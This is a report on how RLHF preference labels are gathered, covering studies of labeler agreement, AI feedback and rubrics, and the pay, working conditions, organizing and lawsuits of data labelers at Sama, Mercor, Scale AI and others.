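Labelers sometimes disagree because they have to give one verdict on two qualities. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), labelers who gave a single overall preference agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. When the researchers asked about the two qualities separately, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, and labelers also agreed more with the researchers. With separate questions, labelers don't have to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. The developer makes that decision later, when balancing the two in training.

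Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked whether developers should want high agreement among labelers. They took comparisons from the 2020 dataset that several labelers had judged. In one, 22 labelers split evenly between two summaries of a question about a road trip, while in another, all 22 chose the same summary. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from such cases and trained a reward model on each.

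The reward model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels best predicted labelers' choices on other comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement pairs did clearly worst. Gooding and Mansoor think unanimous pairs are mostly easy, because one summary is plainly worse, so a model can learn only superficial lessons from them. They also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. In the table, 1 means the scores and ratings give the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

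| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Data with a range of agreement levels helped with coherence and relevance, but high-agreement data was much better for factual consistency. The random sample came first or second on every quality. A developer could reasonably conclude that it should not filter by agreement. This fits the 2020 team's finding that discarding low-confidence labels made its reward model worse.

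Gooding and Mansoor varied which pairs went into training, but all the labels came from people the 2020 team had trained, so the study is not evidence against teaching labelers. They recommend encouraging agreement while leaving room for informed dissent. Their evidence is limited to summaries, and they scored the final policies by word overlap with reference summaries instead of asking people.

### AI feedback and written standards

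By 2025, some developers were using AI feedback, in which a model makes the judgments instead of a human labeler. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), models received the same guideline as the human labelers, with small changes, and up to eight labeled comparisons as examples. This is close to the written part of the 2020 training, but nothing in it corresponds to the office hours or to the labelers' notes that changed the researchers' minds about the news summaries.

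Models do well when judged by agreement. On 300 comparisons in *TaP* (2025), people agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time and with models up to 90.33% of the time. Models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but this is weak evidence of quality because models with similar training can make the same errors, just as three labelers can.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) compared OpenAI's o3 model with 468 online workers who rated 900 responses from AI assistants. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3 scored 0.583 against the workers' average rating, while individual workers scored 0.320 against the average of the others. The researchers again used their own judgment to settle disagreements. When they read cases where o3 and the workers differed, they tended to side with o3, and they thought the workers might have lacked knowledge or time. Because the workers were crowdworkers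 recruited for a study, the result does not show how o3 would compare with labelers whom researchers had taught for months.

Developers can also put a standard into a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or model uses to score an output. InstructGPT's labelers filled in an early version, with yes-or-no questions such as whether an output gave harmful advice. An expert can write a rubric for a single prompt, such as a medical question, and a model can then apply it to thousands of outputs. Other experts can dispute a rubric line by line, which is harder with a labeler's overall impression. But someone still has to choose the criteria and decide how much each one counts.

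Human labelers remain part of the process. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors read a user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several responses. Writing the summary first makes them commit to an interpretation before they judge, as the 2020 notes on summaries did. In its guides, OpenAI describes an excellent response and tells labelers to escalate tasks that raise possible safety concerns.

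Some other developers have disclosed less about how they collect feedback. The survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found no specific information in Google's Gemini papers on how the company trained or screened its labelers, or on how much preference data it collected. Google referred instead to its "best practices on data enrichment". The InstructGPT paper includes its screening cutoffs and labeling instructions, which readers can check and critique, but the Gemini papers lack this detail.

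## Pay and working conditions of labelers

The papers on the 2020 study and InstructGPT describe labeling from the researchers' side. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME magazine in January 2023, presents a very different account by labelers in Kenya who had worked on another OpenAI project. Perrigo interviewed four of them and read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips. The labelers worked for Sama, a San Francisco vendor with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India.

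### Labeling toxic text in Kenya

The labelers in this case read and labeled passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector that could block toxic text in ChatGPT's replies and remove it from the training data of later models. This was not RLHF work, and the labelers did not compare outputs, so the case is not evidence of what OpenAI paid the people who compared summaries or ranked InstructGPT's answers.

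OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Perrigo found that the labelers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Most were at the most junior level, with a basic salary of about $170 a month, a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and commission for accuracy and speed. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. Sama said its labelers could earn from $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid near the top of that range. It added that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

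Three labelers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. A labeler would have nearly eight minutes per passage at 70 a shift and about two minutes at 250. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long.

All four labelers said the work had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions after reading a graphic passage. They said the counseling was unhelpful and that pressure to be productive made sessions rare. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI also said it had understood that labelers could refuse any task without penalty.

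Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked for some illegal images in a separate pilot project. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Employees told TIME that their managers had blamed the cancellation on bad publicity from an earlier TIME article about Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the roughly three dozen labelers moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One labeler recalled telling managers that the work was how they provided for their families.

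### The 2020 conditions beside later accounts

Labelers in the 2020 study received paid training, an hourly wage and explanations of their mistakes, and they could ask the researchers questions. Those who did well had work for the whole project. Two later investigations cover most of these conditions for other labelers.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 people in the United States who do data work for AI systems, and interviewed 15 of them. They spread the survey through social media and worker networks. The form, titled *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, listed support for organizations "working to build worker power" as one aim. People with grievances were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages may not hold for data workers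 in general. The respondents included people who rate search results or check content for safety, as well as people who train language models.

For *You Could Be Next*, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data, many of them through Mercor, a vendor founded in 2023. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. The workers write prompts, ideal answers and rubrics, and grade model outputs. Most of the interviewees used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

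Many later labelers report poor or unpaid training. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of labelers said their employers regularly gave them tasks they weren't adequately trained for. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews, nearly all with people who train language models. It reports that Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, mostly doesn't pay for time spent in training and meetings. Scale also supplied labelers for the 2019 and 2020 studies and for InstructGPT, though possibly on different terms.

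An hourly wage removes the reward for rushing only if the employer pays for all the hours a task takes. Mercor pays by the hour and tracks time with Insightful, software that records what people do on their computers. Chris, a television writer, told Dzieza that colleagues who admitted to exceeding the target time on a task were sometimes gone the next day. So he switched the software off while he read instructions, and worked unpaid whenever he ran over. With a strict target, hourly pay becomes much like piecework, because the labeler earns a fixed maximum per task and isn't paid for extra time. Companies that use such software say they need it to count hours accurately and to stop people from having AI do the work.

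Some labelers get no explanation even when they lose their jobs. On Surge AI's platform, DataAnnotation, people often find out only when they log in and see no tasks. One man who trained voice models never learned whether he lost his job because the quality of his work had slipped or because he had worked too much. People who rate AI answers told AWU-CWA and TechEquity they were frustrated that they, in turn, couldn't give detailed comments that might improve the tool.

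Labelers most need someone to ask when a case is hard. In March 2022, a Sama labeler asked OpenAI's researchers how to classify a story in which it was unclear whether a character had consented to sex. The document Perrigo saw contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. Early recruits to Mercor liked having human supervisors who could answer questions, but Chris said that later requests for guidance were answered with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment."

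Mercor's labelers usually can't ask the developer anything, because they don't know who it is. Managers refer only to "the client", and labelers who discover the name aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues.

Steady work is also harder to find. Mercor paused one woman's first project two days after she joined and canceled it a few days later. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed about Mercor said that as projects went on, demands rose, time limits shrank and pay fell. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta in which some 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos. It then invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour instead of $21, with no team leads and no help channel. A Mercor spokesperson replied that project-based work can "extend, pause, or end at any time", and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

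Some of this instability comes from collecting data in batches. A developer buys a batch, pauses the project to see how the data affects its model, and then orders more, asks for something different or stops. When a developer buys through a vendor that doesn't guarantee its labelers work or pay, the labelers lose income during the pause.

The 2020 team worked closely with its labelers, but it also monitored them and dismissed some. Neither its paper nor the InstructGPT paper includes an independent account from people the researchers turned away or dismissed. OpenAI itself ran the survey in which InstructGPT's labelers said they were glad to have done the work.

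### Advertised rates and earnings

Some labelers now earn far more than Sama's did. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that platforms such as Mercor are recruiting specialists at $100 an hour or more. Dzieza met a playwright making $10,000 a month. But labelers earn the advertised rate only while they have paid work, and getting that work can take a lot of unpaid effort. The woman whose first Mercor project ended after days had applied for dozens of jobs on the platform and got three.

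Unpaid waiting lowers earnings further. Two-thirds of the workers AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said their employers paid them for this time. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435. Eight unpaid hours of waiting would reduce the hourly rate to less than $12. TIME described a study of 250 people on five platforms that AI companies commonly use. They spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid tasks such as looking for work and taking tests.

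The figures in this table measure different things, so a higher number does not always mean a better-paid labeler.

| Who | What the figure measures | US dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Sama, for OpenAI's toxic-text project | What OpenAI paid the vendor | 12.50 |
| Sama's labelers | Take-home pay, according to TIME | 1.32–2.00 |
| Sama's labelers | Take-home pay, according to Sama | 1.46–3.74 |
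| 250 platform workers in 51 countries | Average earnings, counting unpaid time | 2.15 |
| US data workers surveyed in 2025 | Median wage for paid hours | 15 |
| Mercor's video taggers | Rate before and after November 2025 | 21, then 16 |
| Experts recruited in late 2026 | Advertised rate | 100 or more |

Many of the labelers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity wanted to keep their jobs if pay and conditions improved, because they could work from home and choose their hours. About a third reported a disability. One interviewee moved to online work after catching COVID three times at a campus job, with worse lasting symptoms each time. Flexible hours can matter a lot to people who can't take a conventional job, but they help less when tasks appear without warning and disappear within minutes.

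### Organizing and lawsuits

In Kenya, labelers have formed the Data Labelers Association. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI data company, then work a second job posing as a sexual chatbot. He told Koebler (*'AI Is African Intelligence'*, 2026) that he had developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. The association wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to restrictive confidentiality agreements. In February 2026, it held one of its largest events in Nairobi to sign up members. Rojas (*Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*) describes similar campaigns as far away as Colombia.

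Content moderators, who review posts and other material for harmful content, had organized earlier. More than 150 of them, working for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI, formed a union in May 2023, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. Moderators also brought Kenya's best-known lawsuits over this kind of outsourced work. The suits are about Facebook rather than RLHF, but they test whether a foreign technology company can be held responsible for a vendor's employees.

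Meta argued that Kenya's labor court had no power over a company based elsewhere. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024 and let two cases go ahead, the legal site Conflict of Laws reports. In February 2026, a court postponed a ruling in two cases brought by moderators, which delayed the trial, according to Capital News' *Court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta* (2026). Another 30 former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings and accuse Meta and Sama's Kenyan company of abuse and intimidation, according to Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

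Sama may close before the lawsuits are decided. In April 2026, it announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In November, it told creditors that it was closing and selling its assets. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the company blamed lawsuits. Former staff who win in court may find it harder to collect money from the company.

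In the United States, the main dispute is over whether labelers are employees. Vendors often hire them as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or paid leave. The people suing argue that vendors control the work too closely for labelers to count as contractors. The distinction matters for the Meta project because $16 an hour was below California's minimum wage. By March 2026, Dzieza had counted three class actions against Mercor in six months, and Scale AI was settling a similar suit. Another case against Mercor followed in Texas in May. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that the company asked the judge in June to send that case to arbitration, a private process outside the courts.

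Other complaints concern labelers' personal data. *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* (Bindley, 2026) reports that workers accuse Mercor of collecting and exposing their data. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under European data protection law. The complaints allege that Outlier tracks its workers unlawfully and has not fulfilled their requests for their own data, according to a ChatGPT-written summary that Hetzscholdt (2026) published in *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*.

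### Do conditions affect the labels?

AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that poor working conditions lead to riskier AI systems. More than half of the survey respondents with a set time per task felt this was often too short to do the work accurately. These workers are well placed to know, but the survey did not check the accuracy of their labels, so the link to riskier systems remains unproven.

One of Dzieza's interviews provides more direct evidence. A retail expert had to write requests that an AI model could not handle. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked chatbots how to make her request harder for them, then had another chatbot make it sound more human. The client, who was paying for human expertise, got text partly written by AI. This is a single case, but employees of data companies said they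 constantly struggle to screen out such work.

Random mistakes by tired or hurried labelers would harm a reward model less than shared shortcuts. If a deadline pushes hundreds of labelers to use the same chatbots, or to choose whichever answer looks longer and more polished, the model could learn a habit that none of them would defend. The same can happen when a labeling question goes unanswered and a whole team settles on the same wrong guess.

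Harsh monitoring can also hide the problem from managers. When people work off the clock to meet a time target, the target looks realistic in the records, and managers may feel safe lowering it.

Still, labels may be accurate even when conditions are bad, because a vendor can pay little but check the work strictly and replace anyone who fails. The woman whose first project vanished suspected that the $16 job was a test of "how close to the bottom they can scrape without jeopardizing the data". If she was right, concern for label quality would protect labelers only from conditions bad enough to harm the data.

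The 2020 study can't show how pay and working conditions affect the quality of labels, because its labelers all worked under similar arrangements. A direct test would randomly assign similar labelers to different pay schemes, time limits or amounts of feedback, give them the same comparisons, and see whose choices best matched careful judgments made without a deadline. It would also need to check for shared habits.
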